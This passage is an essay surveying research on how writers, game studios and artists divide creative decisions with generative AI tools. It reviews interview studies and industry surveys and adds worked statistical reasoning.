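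Voice matters less to writers whose main contribution is something else. For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers, 11 of them with professional experience, about planning, turning ideas into sentences, reviewing, and keeping track of the process. Those who wrote mainly to convey content, such as academics, kept control of their ideas and let the tool help with the prose. Those who cared most about form did roughly the opposite.

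One of the 15 is a novelist who also writes research papers and would delegate "the vast majority" of a paper's write-up because the conventions are so rigid. In fiction, the same person keeps control of every sentence, including deliberate comma splices that a tool would correct, and cares less about ideas because many of them are already in the culture. The difference therefore can't come only from temperament or distrust of AI.

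Reza and colleagues also found that writers gave the tool more to do when time was short, the task mattered little, they doubted their own skill, or they trusted the tool. Only some of these are good reasons to review less. Careless review may do little harm if an email is unimportant, but a deadline doesn't make a mistake less harmful, and a writer who delegates for lack of skill is less able to judge the result.

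### Competing with the tool or managing it

For *AI Rivalry as a Craft*, Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025) interviewed 25 writing professionals in the United States between March and June 2024. The writers had almost 18 years of experience on average, and their jobs ranged from poet and screenwriter to paralegal and search-engine editor. Twenty used ChatGPT. The evidence is mostly what they recalled about their work, although the interviewers invited them to share their screens and show examples.

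Some writers who resisted the tools tried to outdo them. A local newspaper journalist added interviews and neighbourhood detail that a content farm could not easily copy. Another journalist kept a log for his editor of which articles he had written himself and which with AI. A brand writer had less freedom, because her agency required staff to generate text first and then edit it. She sneaked in a couple of her own paragraphs "just to feel better", even though it took longer.

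Refusing to use generative tools did not always protect the quality of the work. A screenwriter who opposed the tools and kept them out of her scripts still did less research, wrote fewer drafts, and reviewed her work less thoroughly, because clients now wanted scripts faster and for far less money. She feared that they would otherwise hire someone who used AI.

Those who embraced the tools took on what Varanasi and colleagues call AI managerial labour: writing and refining prompts, cleaning up and checking the output, and rearranging other work to make time for it. A paralegal drafting a green card application needed a business plan for the client and did not know how to write one, so she asked ChatGPT for a market analysis and financial projections. She learned to set aside two or three hours for the prompting because she lost track of her reasoning if she came back days later. She had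 time and could reject the output, but she knew little about finance and so had little basis for judging it.

Another professional had handed over hours of background research to a generative tool and no longer paid for the databases once used for it. This saves money but makes it harder to check the tool's output against the original sources.

Four participants delegated tasks that were important to their jobs but that they found difficult and had little interest in learning. One of them, a marketing writer trained in technical writing, needed copy that sounded "bubbly" and "techy". He could recognise that style but struggled to produce it, so he used a tool. He needed the voice of the client's audience rather than his own, so his case contradicts that of the science journalists less than it seems to. He could judge which of two versions was better, but would find it harder to repair one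 that was nearly right.

A later survey of 403 writing professionals links a collaborative attitude toward the tools with higher reported productivity but weaker maintenance of skills (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, 2026).

### When a tool replaces a colleague's reading

The owner of a publishing house for science-based content told Varanasi and colleagues that ChatGPT had replaced the entire writing staff. The owner used to explain every edit, wait two days for the revision, and comfort writers after rejecting their manuscripts. With ChatGPT, the owner said, "it's easy to keep beating on it" until the text changes.

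This strengthens review in one respect, because the owner can reject a draft ten times without hurting anyone or waiting for a reply. But the house now has fewer people who know the material and can say no. A writer who had researched an article could object that an edit made the science wrong, and some of the friction the owner was glad to lose may have been such objections. A chatbot can point out a mistake when asked, but it has no reputation at stake and no reason to refuse a deadline.

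Changing the order of review has a milder effect. A writer of text for apps was working on zoning rules for a government agency, and the expert she consulted took four or five days to answer a question. She began asking ChatGPT first and sending the expert a finished draft. The expert's review is still a safeguard, but correcting a draft differs from answering an open question, and a busy expert may correct what is on the page without noticing what is missing.

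Many freelancers have nobody whose feedback a tool would replace. One science journalist in the study by Nishal and colleagues said that human feedback on a pitch "almost never happens", and would treat a tool's comments as a starting point. Others preferred peers who knew their voice, or wanted to talk to a friend because the job is lonely. Some of the writers who spoke to Reza and colleagues were happy to have AI proofread at the last minute. But one did not trust it to judge whether people would understand a text, and asked colleagues and friends with different levels of expertise instead.

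A second reader is useful largely because they miss different errors than the writer does. Suppose a draft has 100 errors and the writer misses 20. A colleague who misses 30% of all errors, regardless of which ones the writer missed, would leave 6 of those 20 in the text. A tool that misses 20% in the same independent way would leave 4. But if the tool wrote the draft, its errors may sound right both to the writer and to the tool when it checks. Suppose it still misses 20 of the 100, but 12 of these are among the writer's 20. Then 12 errors remain, twice as many as with the colleague, even though the tool catches more errors overall.

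None of these studies measured how often a writer and a tool miss the same errors. A publisher could use planted errors to measure this too, by comparing which ones each misses.

### Sliders that did nothing

Writers who say they remain in control may be responding partly to how the software looks. For *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three programs that did almost the same thing. Each sent the writer's text to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and added a paragraph to the end. The first looked like a chat with a robot called Wordsworth. The second, Autowrite, had menus for tone and style, and sliders for creativity and verbosity. The third, Magic Quill, had a single sparkling button.

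The researchers reviewed commercial writing software in May 2024 and then studied eighteen writers, nine of them professional. Six writers used each program for 15 minutes under observation and then gave an interview. The researchers did not tell them that Autowrite's menus and sliders had no effect on the text.

Five of the six Autowrite users nevertheless regarded these controls as important. One, an AI consultant, said being able to adjust the parameters gave her more control over her work. A novelist said such controls would make him less resistant to using a program like this. The sixth user, who works on film props and art direction, is the only one quoted as noticing that the sliders didn't seem to do much.

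The egg in the title comes from another novelist, who recalled a story that shoppers in the 1950s felt they were cheating when they used instant pancake batter, until the makers told them to add an egg the recipe did not need. The sliders served much the same purpose for some writers.

Carrera and colleagues also conclude that the chat interface led people to base their sense of ownership on ideas more than on sentences, but the evidence for this is thinner. Three of the four writers they quote on the point were non-professionals, who tended to value ideas whichever program they used. According to the participant list, one of those three was assigned to Autowrite, not the chat interface. A professional novelist who did use the chat no longer felt she was the author, because the program had put its own language directly into her text.

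Several of these writers saw editing as their source of control, and they could in fact delete any sentence they disliked, so the slider result does not mean that all of them were deceived about their control. Reza and colleagues' participants similarly wanted suggestions they could refuse, and felt they lost ownership when the tool wrote directly into the document.

### The decisions side by side

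The table compares the studies by decision. "Observed" means a researcher watched the writer work, "recalled" means the writer described past or usual practice, and "hypothetical" means the writer reacted to a tool that did not exist.

| Decision | What some writers hand over | What others keep | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A songwriter finds a theme and title with ChatGPT | Science journalists want the core idea to be theirs | Observed (Guo and colleagues); hypothetical (Nishal and colleagues) |
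| Plot or argument | A romance novelist lets the tool create a main plot, then regrets it | Content-focused writers keep the logic of the argument | Recalled (Guo and colleagues; Reza and colleagues) |
| Facts | A thriller writer researches with ChatGPT; a paralegal asks it for projections | Science journalists choose and check the sources | Observed (Guo and colleagues); recalled (Varanasi and colleagues); hypothetical (Nishal and colleagues) |
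| Sentences | Romance novelists generate scenes and edit them | A literary novelist guards every sentence | Observed (Guo and colleagues); recalled (Reza and colleagues) |
| Voice | A marketing writer borrows the voice of an audience | Science journalists refuse a tone slider | Recalled (Varanasi and colleagues); hypothetical (Nishal and colleagues) |
| Final text | Writers leave last-minute proofreading to the tool | Writers insist on the final say | Recalled (Reza and colleagues) |

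Approval of the final text may be the only decision that every writer keeps. Writers agree most about this decision, but the evidence for it is also the weakest. The researchers observed only half an hour of drafting, so they saw writers accept and reject passages but did not see them approve a finished book. Some published novels still contain a chatbot's reply, so an author can have the final say without noticing everything in the text.

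Most of the fieldwork whose dates are known took place in 2024 or earlier, and the models have improved greatly since. Some writers refused the tool because its prose was poor. One of Reza and colleagues' participants said there were always a few things to object to in any paragraph, and a writer like that might well delegate more to a current model. Other limits had little to do with quality, and for some writers a better imitation of their style is a reason to hand over less. A professional screenwriter in the same study said they would feel "a little violated" by a model trained to imitate their style. A fantasy novelist whom Guo and colleagues observed already attributed 30% to 35% of the work to the AI, partly because it copied the novelist's style so well.

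## How game studios assign decisions

In a game studio, artists, programmers, producers, marketers and managers share the decisions, and a generative tool can change which of them decides. An artist may lose a decision to a colleague who uses one, even though a person still makes it. A novelist, by contrast, can let a chatbot plot one book and still plot the next one herself.

Ternar, Denisova and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Game Development*, combined ten qualitative studies of people making games with these tools. Interviews can't be averaged like measurements, so the team used meta-ethnography, which works with three layers of interpretation. The first is a participant's own account, such as an artist saying that she had to redraw a generated background. The second is the original researchers' conclusions from many such accounts, for instance that image generators are unreliable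 for backgrounds. Ternar and colleagues compared these conclusions across studies and labelled where two matched or contradicted each other, and where one added examples or a new condition to another. The third layer is the nine broader themes they then wrote from the clusters of linked conclusions.

Despite the method's name, most of the ten studies are not ethnographies. Vimpari and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals at Finnish studios. Lankes and Stockl had three Austrian experts do design tasks with ChatGPT, and Alharthi surveyed 42 professionals and interviewed nine of them. *I'm a Solo Developer but AI is My New Ill-Informed Co-Worker* (Panchanadikar and Freeman, 2024) analysed about 3,000 online posts by independent developers. Begemann and Hutson kept a diary of their own ten-day project, and Shields and colleagues looked back on the making of an educational game. Grow and Khosmood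 ran a ChatGPT game jam, a short event where people make games, but only two participants answered the closing survey. French and colleagues studied students in British classrooms, and Majgaard studied students in Danish ones. Only Boucher and colleagues embedded an observer with developers for a whole project.

Ternar and colleagues rated the quality of four studies as high, three as medium and three as low. Contradictions were rare, at about 2% of the 105 links among the studies of game production, partly because the studies seldom addressed the same question. Only 12% of the links joined matching conclusions, while just over half added a new condition or mechanism.

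### Correction, early ideas and contested savings

None of the ten studies, which cover tools in use up to mid-2025, found evidence that generated material could go into a game without human revision. Unedited 3D models rarely met a project's technical and stylistic requirements. Backgrounds needed more correction than characters, which is surprising because digital painters were happy to leave backgrounds to the tools. The difference is perhaps because a game may need dozens of matching backgrounds, while an illustration needs only one.

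The need for revision is weaker evidence of human judgment than it sounds. Someone who makes part of an image transparent so that the game's software can use it may decide nothing about how the game looks. If better tools make such fixes unnecessary, they also remove one reason people had to open the file and look at it, so a studio that wants people to keep looking will need to give them another reason.

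The studies also agree that developers found the tools most useful early on, for ideas and rough prototypes. Ternar and colleagues describe this as support for human choice, since people select and rework the ideas. But these ideas, like the painters' generated sketches, may still influence the finished game more than a late correction does.

Claims that the tools save time were best supported at the same early stage. Art teams reported that image generation did not speed up work on backgrounds that had to go into the game, and in one tightly specified classroom exercise, manual editing was faster than using the tool. Correcting the output used up much of the time saved by generating it. A producer who sees ten concepts in an hour and schedules the rest of the project at that pace will therefore leave too little time for review.

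Ternar and colleagues recommend that studios set acceptance criteria for each type of asset, record where generated material came from, and check again when a model changes. These are sensible ways to give reviewers a standard and some power to reject material. But only four extracted conclusions concern such organisational controls, compared with 16 on human correction, and researchers have rarely observed the controls in use.

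Developers disagreed about authorship, especially whether prompting, selecting and editing count as creative work. Students readily called generative AI a teammate, while professionals tended to call it a tool when their authorship or responsibility was at stake.

### Eleven weeks with new developers

Boucher, Smith and Telliel (2024), in *Is Resistance Futile?*, followed 26 interns through a 2023 summer programme in Massachusetts. The interns, whose median age was 21, had 11 weeks to take mobile games from first idea to app store. They spent the first four weeks forming teams and testing prototypes, then had to deliver two builds a week. Boucher, a game developer, took daily notes in the studio, ate lunch with the teams and sometimes answered their programming questions. The researchers also recorded 20 interviews, which lasted nine minutes on average.

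The programme's directors encouraged everyone to use generative tools, but most of the artists avoided them. One team tried image generators on a cyberpunk game about crabs and got misshapen heaps of limbs. Another artist found that prompting took longer than drawing. Several objected to models trained on artists' work without permission or payment. One had doubts even about using them for early material that would never appear in the game, because pre-production is when artists add their own ideas and work out what the game contains. The ten studies found AI most useful at this same stage.

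Programmers hesitated at first, then accepted Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, and largely stopped arguing about it. One saw code more as a solution than as personal work. Another said the tool saved thinking time as well as typing, because saying "Oh yeah, that looks right" was sometimes faster than planning the code. This programmer had moved from planning code to approving it and considered the change a benefit, which is the study's clearest account of someone giving up a decision.

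Some errors in code are easier to notice than errors in pictures, because a faulty function may crash the game. But a function that makes the hero jump slightly too high will still run, and somebody has to notice that the jump feels wrong. Another programmer, an intern, took back some control over two weeks by asking less often for whole scripts and more often for single functions with a defined job.

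The artists were in a good position to refuse the tools, because the directors only encouraged their use and no client was ready to offer lower pay. P10, the painter at a large game company who adopted AI because his colleagues had, was under far more pressure.

In *Examining the Trajectory of Early Professionals' use of Generative AI*, Boucher, Chen and colleagues found that a year later, in 2024, every team in the same programme used AI, and many art assets in the published games came from generators. None of the 2023 games had contained generated art. But the interns had also changed, and the researchers do not regard the comparison as conclusive. The 2024 group came from schools in the United Arab Emirates, and nearly half had never made a game. It had only two or three trained artists in total, compared with two or three per team in 2023, and these few artists still disliked the tools.

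Near the end of the 2024 programme, an artist refused to change some assets. The team's producer used an AI-generated placeholder until the day before launch, and relations in the team suffered. The placeholder let work continue despite the artist's refusal. Without the generator, the producer would probably have had to persuade the artist, find another artist or drop the change.

### A weapon, a style and a bug

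*Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) reports 20 interviews at American and European studios that had all adopted AI to some degree. The studios ranged from small independents to "AAA" companies, which make the most expensive games. Ahmed, a games industry veteran at the Wharton School, spoke to people in many roles, but most of the quotations about artists' attitudes come from managers and executives. Three of the cases show how differently studios can divide decisions.

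| Decision | Who framed the options | Who chose | Who could refuse | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations on a weapon | The concept artist, by drawing the original | The concept artist | The artist could reject variations, but perhaps not the tool | A chief technology officer |
| Visual style of a game | The marketing team, with 16 generated styles | The marketers, guided by the reactions of a test audience | Probably management; the account mentions no art director | A chief technology officer |
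| Fix for a bug | The player who reported it, and the tool | The tool, which built one fix | Whoever reviewed the prototype | A chief executive, in a demonstration |

The concept artist was reluctant to use AI when the studio hired her. Now she draws one weapon, has the tool make variations and picks the nine best. How much judgment this takes depends on how many variations the tool makes, which the officer did not say. With ten, she only discards the worst, but with 90 she rejects nine out of every ten. Either way, she can compare them with her own original, so this looks like deliberate delegation with a real standard. Like the painter who hands over a sleeve, she may still miss something she would have noticed while drawing. The officer also said that she "cannot work without it". He meant this as praise, but it could equally mean that her skill is declining.

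The marketing team wanted to know which style the game's audience would like. Commissioning 16 styles would once have required several concept artists, who might have defended their proposals or warned against one. Ahmed classes the exercise as concept testing, not production. But the officer says the test produced a winner, "which is the game they're now developing", so it settled the look of the real product. An art director might have objected that a style which attracts people in an advertisement becomes tiring after forty hours of play.

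Marketers had a say in how products looked long before AI, as the book cover meetings show, and a test audience may know its own taste better than an art director does. But with so many options, a winner is also easier to find by accident. Suppose that all 16 styles are equally good, that 2% of people click on any of them, and that the studio shows each style to 5,000 people. The standard error of each measured rate is then

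√(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

The highest of 16 such results is, on average, about 1.77 standard errors above the true rate, so the apparent winner would score about 2.35% and seem more than a sixth better than it is. With only three styles, the best would average about 2.17%. These figures are invented, and Ahmed does not describe the studio's test. Testing the leading styles a second time would guard against this error.

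In the third case, the head of an independent studio demonstrated an automated process at a technology conference. A player reports a bug in a chat channel, a bot turns the report into a ticket, and the coding tool Cursor builds a working prototype of a fix. The prototype is ready for review within minutes, and nobody has to look at the report before then.

This gives up very little if the game crashes, since everyone wants the crash fixed. But if a player complains that a monster is impossible to beat, the designer may have wanted it nearly impossible and would have closed the ticket. Now a reviewer receives a finished prototype with an easier monster. The reviewer can still reject it, but has to remember to ask whether there was a problem at all, as well as whether the fix works. A programmer at a larger studio, who contacted the speaker, had a colleague who still copied bug reports from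 one system to another by hand. The work is dull, but a person who reads every report may notice when one isn't about a bug.

### Work that crosses departments

Ahmed also found people doing work that once belonged to another department. At one studio without a designer, an engineer generated 30 icons in a day instead of waiting weeks for a contractor. The engineer now set the standard for the art and judged the icons "good enough", and the studio went on to build more of the game around AI art.

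Artists also began making more decisions. One artist who had never programmed began turning his creative direction directly into code, with help from more technical colleagues. An art manager said that artists now handle some performance problems that used to require a developer. These artists can decide how their work behaves in the game as well as how it looks, without first persuading a programmer to make time.

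The exchange may be uneven. TechSpot's report on a 2026 industry survey puts AI use at 30% at game studios and 58% at publishing, support and marketing firms. If the people who promote games use the tools more than the people who make them, more cases like the 16 styles seem likely.

In the pilot projects Ahmed describes, artists objected most when a tool came close to their creative judgment. Ahmed reports no objections to automatic conversion of old graphics files, and artists broadly supported automating repetitive updates to standard assets. A model tuned to produce concept art in the studio's style met more resistance and needed more support from executives. At one mobile studio, an art director promised to support the work and then protest elsewhere. In such a case, the decision moves to management before the tool makes any pictures.

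### Larian redraws its limits

Players can also push a studio to change its rules, as they did within a few weeks at Larian, the Belgian studio that made *Baldur's Gate 3*. In December 2025 its chief executive, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that staff used generative AI to explore ideas and develop concept art, but that the studio's next game, *Divinity*, would contain no AI-generated content. The interview caused an outcry online, and Vincke then explained that artists used the tools for references and rough compositions, which they replaced with original concept art.

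In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2026, Vincke announced that Larian would stop using generative AI to develop concept art, so that nobody could dispute where the art came from. Other departments would continue to experiment with it. If Larian ever generated assets for the game itself, it would use a model trained on data the studio owned.

The December rule covered the finished game, and the January rule added an early stage of the work, where an artist can repaint every part of a generated composition and still be following its layout. Vincke justified the new rule by the origin of the art, but it also guards against this influence. The rule is a public promise made under pressure, and outsiders cannot check how the artists work.

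### Why independent developers want a subordinate

Small independent teams often have no separate art or marketing department, so the same few people make most of the decisions. For *A Potential Teammate?*, Panchanadikar and Freeman (2026) interviewed 15 independent developers between April and July 2024 about whether AI could be a teammate. The developers found AI lacking in both independence (the ability to act on one's own initiative) and interdependence (the ability to respond to what others on the team need).

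One game developer said that human colleagues come over with new ideas, while AI only responds to prompts. Another complained that AI recommends whatever technology is popular and ignores the team's standards. A third defined a teammate as someone whose wishes for the project she has to consider, and said that AI has no taste of its own. A tool with no wishes for the project won't compete for control of the game or object to ideas that would harm it.

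Some of these complaints are now out of date. Seven of Ahmed's 20 interviewees had set up notes or custom chatbots that kept context between sessions, and the bug process starts work without anyone writing a prompt. The objection about taste depends less on which version of the software people use.

The developers were more enthusiastic about subordinate roles for AI. One imagined it as a "line developer" that makes small pieces for a person to assemble like LEGO, and also wanted it to check the project every hour and tell two people to talk when their work diverged. Another wanted planning software to lay out the work using each person's rate of completing tasks. The developers would not let a tool direct the art, but they were willing to let it do part of a manager's job. Panchanadikar and Freeman treat these roles as coordination, separate from creative decisions, but deciding who works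 on what and which disagreements need a meeting can change a game considerably.

In *A Dual Role Collision*, Panchanadikar, Hu and Freeman (2026) report 16 interviews about AI's social role. They recruited through the same forums in the same months, so the two groups probably overlap and should not count as independent confirmation. Independent developers often learn by showing unfinished work to peers for criticism. A tool that helps make the work and then praises it could replace some of that criticism.

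One developer found AI more empathetic than people because it has no interests of its own, while another compared it to a "yes-man", much as a romance novelist had. A third said that Midjourney makes attractive pictures but cannot reason about why a suit of armour should carry a particular motif, a question that peers might ask. Much of this evidence is worry about what could happen, and the researchers did not measure whether developers who used AI asked for less criticism. One participant rejected AI's social role entirely, saying that support calculated by a program did not motivate him.

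### Large studios, small teams and studios built around AI

*The Adoption of Generative AI in Video Game Production* (Heslinga, Chiesa and Loots, 2025) compared four studios. The small studios used generative AI for prototype art, communication and data analysis. The large ones hesitated because of concerns about intellectual property, security and technical readiness, but invested heavily in their own AI research. In all four, poor output and poor fit with the production process limited adoption.

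A large studio's caution can therefore be mistaken for a reserved zone. If lawyers and security staff set the limit, it may disappear once they are satisfied, whatever the artists think. Similarly, Ahmed found that one AAA studio built a secure private chatbot that didn't work well enough, and that studios adopted commercial versions once these offered sufficient data protection. They usually gave employees access without training them or assessing how it would affect their work.

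Large studios have more people who can object, and more specialists whose standards don't depend on the tool. Small teams have fewer of both, so a decision more easily passes to whoever needs the asset and can generate it. That person may know the game very well. The engineer with the icons worked at a studio that had no art director, and the alternative was an outside contractor.

Only three of the 20 studios in Ahmed's interviews used AI throughout their teams, and all three had built their processes around it from the start. Such studios relied on generalists, and one had just five technical staff. The head of product at an early-stage studio said a vertical slice, a short finished sample of a game, took four weeks instead of the usual four months. Much of the time saved comes from fewer handovers between specialists.

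Each handover also gave another person a chance to object. Suppose an unsuitable asset passes four specialists, each with an independent 30% chance of stopping it. About 24% of such assets (0.7⁴) get through, so one generalist would have to catch 76% to do as well. This calculation favours the specialists somewhat, because colleagues often miss the same faults and handovers create misunderstandings. A generalist who knows the whole game may also notice that an attractive asset doesn't belong in it.

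In most of these accounts, judgment moved to other people more than to the tool. Marketers chose a style, an engineer approved icons, a producer worked around an artist's refusal, and executives backed a concept art model. Judgment moved to the tool most where it acted before anyone had defined the problem, as with the bug report.

The AI tool may also influence the standard used to judge its work. Studios built around AI keep design documents that describe the intended game for the tool, and sometimes the AI updates these documents. A generated level may then match a document the tool has revised without matching what anyone on the team wanted, so the reviewer needs to know which changes a person approved.

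The leaders Ahmed interviewed said AI could not replace strategic planning, because people come to understand and support a plan by making it together. A chief executive valued "the thinking and reflection that happens in doing the plan" above the plan itself. Ahmed concludes that AI does poorly where the process matters and well where mainly the output matters. The intern who wanted to protect pre-production made the same argument about art, and the science journalists made it about drafting. Executives can set this limit on AI themselves, but artists usually need someone above them to agree.

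## What surveys count

Interviews can show that a marketing team picked a game's style from 16 generated ones, but not how often this happens, which surveys seem better suited to measure. Surveys' headline figures for AI use range from 15% of visual artists to 94% of game studios, but much of that range comes from who answered and what they were asked. Figures for particular tasks are more useful, because someone who writes emails with a chatbot gives up no creative judgment, while someone who gets a premise from one may give up a lot.

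### Why 36% and 90% can describe the same industry

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January. In it, 36% said they use generative tools in their own job, and 52% said their company or department uses them. Lane reports in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (2026) that the personal figure had reached 40% by November. GDC gives a margin of error of three points for January. If November's is the same, the four-point rise has a margin of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, so it could be due to chance.

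The gap between personal and company use matters because people who don't use the tools may still work with what colleagues generate. Among non-users, 35% said their company uses the tools, which is about 22% of all respondents (0.64 × 0.35). The other 30 points of the 52% who reported company use must come from users, about 82% of whom reported it. The remaining 18% of users did not. Some of them probably work alone, and others may not have told their employer.

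Asking about studios instead of people produces much higher numbers. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) describes 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders, more than half of whom said AI was not deeply embedded in production. A studio counts as a user if anyone there uses AI. GDC found that 30% of people at game studios use generative tools. If each person in a studio of eight independently had a 30% chance of using them, 94% of such studios (1 − 0.7⁸) would have at least one user. The two figures are compatible, although use isn't actually independent, since studios set policies and colleagues copy each other.

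A Google Cloud survey is harder to reconcile with GDC's because both counted people. The Harris Poll surveyed 615 game developers in the United States, South Korea, Norway, Finland and Sweden in June and July 2025, and 90% said they used AI in their work. At least three things could explain the difference.

One difference between the Google Cloud and GDC surveys is who answered them. According to GamesBeat's *90% of games devs are using AI in workflows* (2025), 86% of the developers in Google Cloud's survey worked at companies with 500 or more employees. In GDC's sample, only about three in ten worked at companies with 250 or more. It isn't obvious that company size alone raises AI use, since some large studios have held back for legal and security reasons. Google Cloud did not weight the answers, and its stated margin of error of 3.9 points covers only chance variation, not a skewed sample.

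A survey's wording also affects what it counts. Google Cloud's press release *90% of Games Developers Already Using AI in Workflows* (2025) first describes the 90% as using generative AI, then a few paragraphs later as using "some form of AI". In the games industry, "AI" has long meant the code that controls opponents. The full report, *How developers are using generative AI*, also counts adaptive difficulty, game balancing and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters among the uses of "AI agents". Games did all of these before generative chatbots existed, so a programmer who adjusts how guards chase the player might truthfully answer yes without having used a generative tool.

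The sponsor, Google Cloud, also has an interest in the result. It sells computing and AI models to studios, and it announced partnerships with several games companies alongside the survey. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in the choice of questions and the description of the answers than in invented numbers. The report lists cost, staff training, and privacy or intellectual property among the main challenges of using AI, but not objections from artists. In GDC's survey, 64% of people in visual and technical arts said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry.

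Nobody has repeated one survey with the other's wording, so how much each cause contributes is unknown. High figures elsewhere may also reflect work that involves little creative judgment. Haddick (2026), in *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*, reports that Japanese developers use AI mainly for debugging.

### Five per cent of whom?

GDC asked only respondents who use generative tools what they use them for, and let them choose several answers. These users were 36% of all respondents, so multiplying each answer's share by 0.36 gives its share of all respondents.

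| Use | Share of users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Emails, scheduling and other daily tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Code assistance | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Asset generation | 19% | 7% |
| Procedural generation | 10% | 4% |
| Player-facing features | 5% | 1.8% |

The last row is 36% × 5% = 1.8%, or about 41 of 2,300 people. Because GDC rounded both percentages, the true figure for the sample could be from 1.6% to 2.0%. Reading the 5% as a share of the industry overstates the figure almost threefold.

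The 1.8% is a share of people, not of games. One programmer can put a talking shopkeeper into a game that 200 colleagues work on and two million people play. Someone who generates a wall texture would probably tick "asset generation" rather than "player-facing features", even though players see the texture. The denominator also includes marketers, executives and investors, many of whom never make anything for a game.

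By these figures, about four times as many people use the tools for research or brainstorming as for making assets, which fits what developers said in interviews.

Even when surveys are compared by task, differences in who was sampled still affect the results. In Google Cloud's survey, 36% of respondents said they personally used AI for level design, animation and dialogue writing, five times GDC's share for generating assets. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain it.

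### How many writers publish generated text

*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) surveyed 1,481 writers in August and September 2025. It reports that 61% use AI tools and 7% have published AI-generated text, but neither figure is a percentage of all 1,481 writers.

The 61% is the share of AI users among 1,190 writing professionals, such as journalists, marketers and ghostwriters. Bernoff counted 291 fiction authors separately, and only 42% of them use AI. Across both groups, the figure is about 57%. "AI tools" here includes the grammar checker Grammarly and the transcription service Otter.ai as well as chatbots.

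The 7% refers only to writing professionals who use AI, so it is about 4% of all 1,190, or about 51 people. It also counts only text published "without significant editing". A much larger group, 63% of users or about 38% of all writing professionals, generate text and then edit it further. Presumably they publish much of it, since most of them publish edited text for a living. The share who have published AI-generated text is therefore between 4% and roughly 40%, depending on how much editing makes a text the writer's own. A novelist who keeps 800 words of a generated scene and rewrites 200 could reasonably give either answer.

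Among fiction authors who use AI, 11% generate text for publication without significant editing at least weekly; they are about 13 of the 291 people surveyed. The 7% for other writers includes people who do this only sometimes, so the practice may be more frequent among fiction authors who use AI, but 13 people are too few to conclude much more.

Other answers suggest that many writers use the tools to check their work. Among professionals who use AI, 51% ask it to find flaws and inconsistencies in their writing, and 46% have it play devil's advocate. This could strengthen their review if the tool finds faults they would have missed.

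The 61% also depends heavily on who took part. Use ranged from 84% of "thought leadership" writers, who write opinion pieces for executives and experts, to 44% of journalists and 33% of copy editors. A larger share of copy editors would have lowered the figure. Bernoff recruited participants through professional networks and newsletters, not at random. Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that supplies human writers, paid for the survey but did not review the findings before publication. Gotham's interest in the results is less clear than Google's, because it might gain both from writers who produce more with AI and from clients who distrust it.

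### Rivals, collaborators and their skills

Counting uses doesn't show whether writers keep the ability to judge the results. Varanasi and colleagues approached this question by surveying 403 writing professionals. They measured how far each person saw generative AI as a rival and as a collaborator, with statements such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." They also asked how the effort people put into developing 21 skills had changed since they started using the tools.

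Writers who saw the tool more as a rival reported putting more effort into maintaining their skills. The standardised coefficient was 0.23, so a writer one standard deviation higher on rivalry scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher on skill maintenance, after adjusting for collaboration, age, sex and education. Writers who saw the tool more as a collaborator reported higher productivity (0.31) and job satisfaction (0.19).

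The paper's regressions don't support a conclusion as strong as the one in its abstract, that these benefits of collaboration come "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration". Collaboration had no clear association with skill maintenance overall, and a small positive one with the maintenance of cognitive skills. Of the four groups that Varanasi and colleagues compared, the 146 writers who scored high on both attitudes reported the most skill maintenance, though the groups did not differ reliably on writing skills.

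Attitudes of rivalry and collaboration, together with the three background factors, accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in skill maintenance. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already work hard at their craft may be more inclined to see a machine as a competitor. Varanasi and colleagues' survey measured effort rather than skill, partly because professionals may not notice when their own skills decline.

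The sample can't show how common either attitude is, because the researchers screened for people with both positive and negative views. One pattern in it does suggest that writers delegate deliberately. In all four groups, writers used the tools least for tasks in which they considered themselves expert, which are the tasks they are best able to judge, and more for work that was difficult, repetitive or inessential.

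### Pressure in both directions

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They found that 85% never use generative AI in their work and 92% strongly dislike it. Yet 45% come across AI-generated images in their practice every day. Some clients send them generated pictures to build on, so an artist who refuses to use the tools may still start from an AI-generated composition.

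About a third of the artists said bosses or clients had encouraged them to use AI, about a third said they had been discouraged, and 32% said neither. Some chose "neither" because they had heard both. One illustrator has publishing clients who forbid AI and advertising clients who are more relaxed about it.

Encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers, and discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients. An animator said AI was "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". A scientific illustrator and concept artist said that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone caught using it. The interviews with digital painters, many of whom worked for large game companies, showed mainly pressure to use AI, but an equally true account of freelance illustration could have shown mainly pressure to avoid it.

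A third of the artists (33%) said that clients or employers now expect work faster, and 65% had seen no change. Since 85% never use the tools, at least 18% of the sample (85 + 33 − 100) must never use them and still face shorter deadlines. These artists have less time to judge their own work, even though no tool does any of that work for them.

This sample probably leans towards opponents of AI. Most participants answered invitations that began in the social network of the first author, a professional illustrator. The invitation described a study of AI's impact on the workplace, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views, so the 85% is a poor estimate for all visual artists. The even split in pressure may be more reliable, because an artist who hates AI can have either kind of boss. However, some participants choose clients who also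 reject AI.

Managers also influence whether writers use AI. Bernoff asked people at companies, or at agencies with more than ten staff, who had decided that they should use AI. Of these, 67% had decided for themselves, while managers had suggested it to 19% and required it of 14%. In GDC's survey, 6% said their company makes generative tools mandatory, and 16% said it bans them. For most people in these two surveys, then, using AI was formally a choice, though a manager's suggestion can be hard to refuse.

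### People entering the profession

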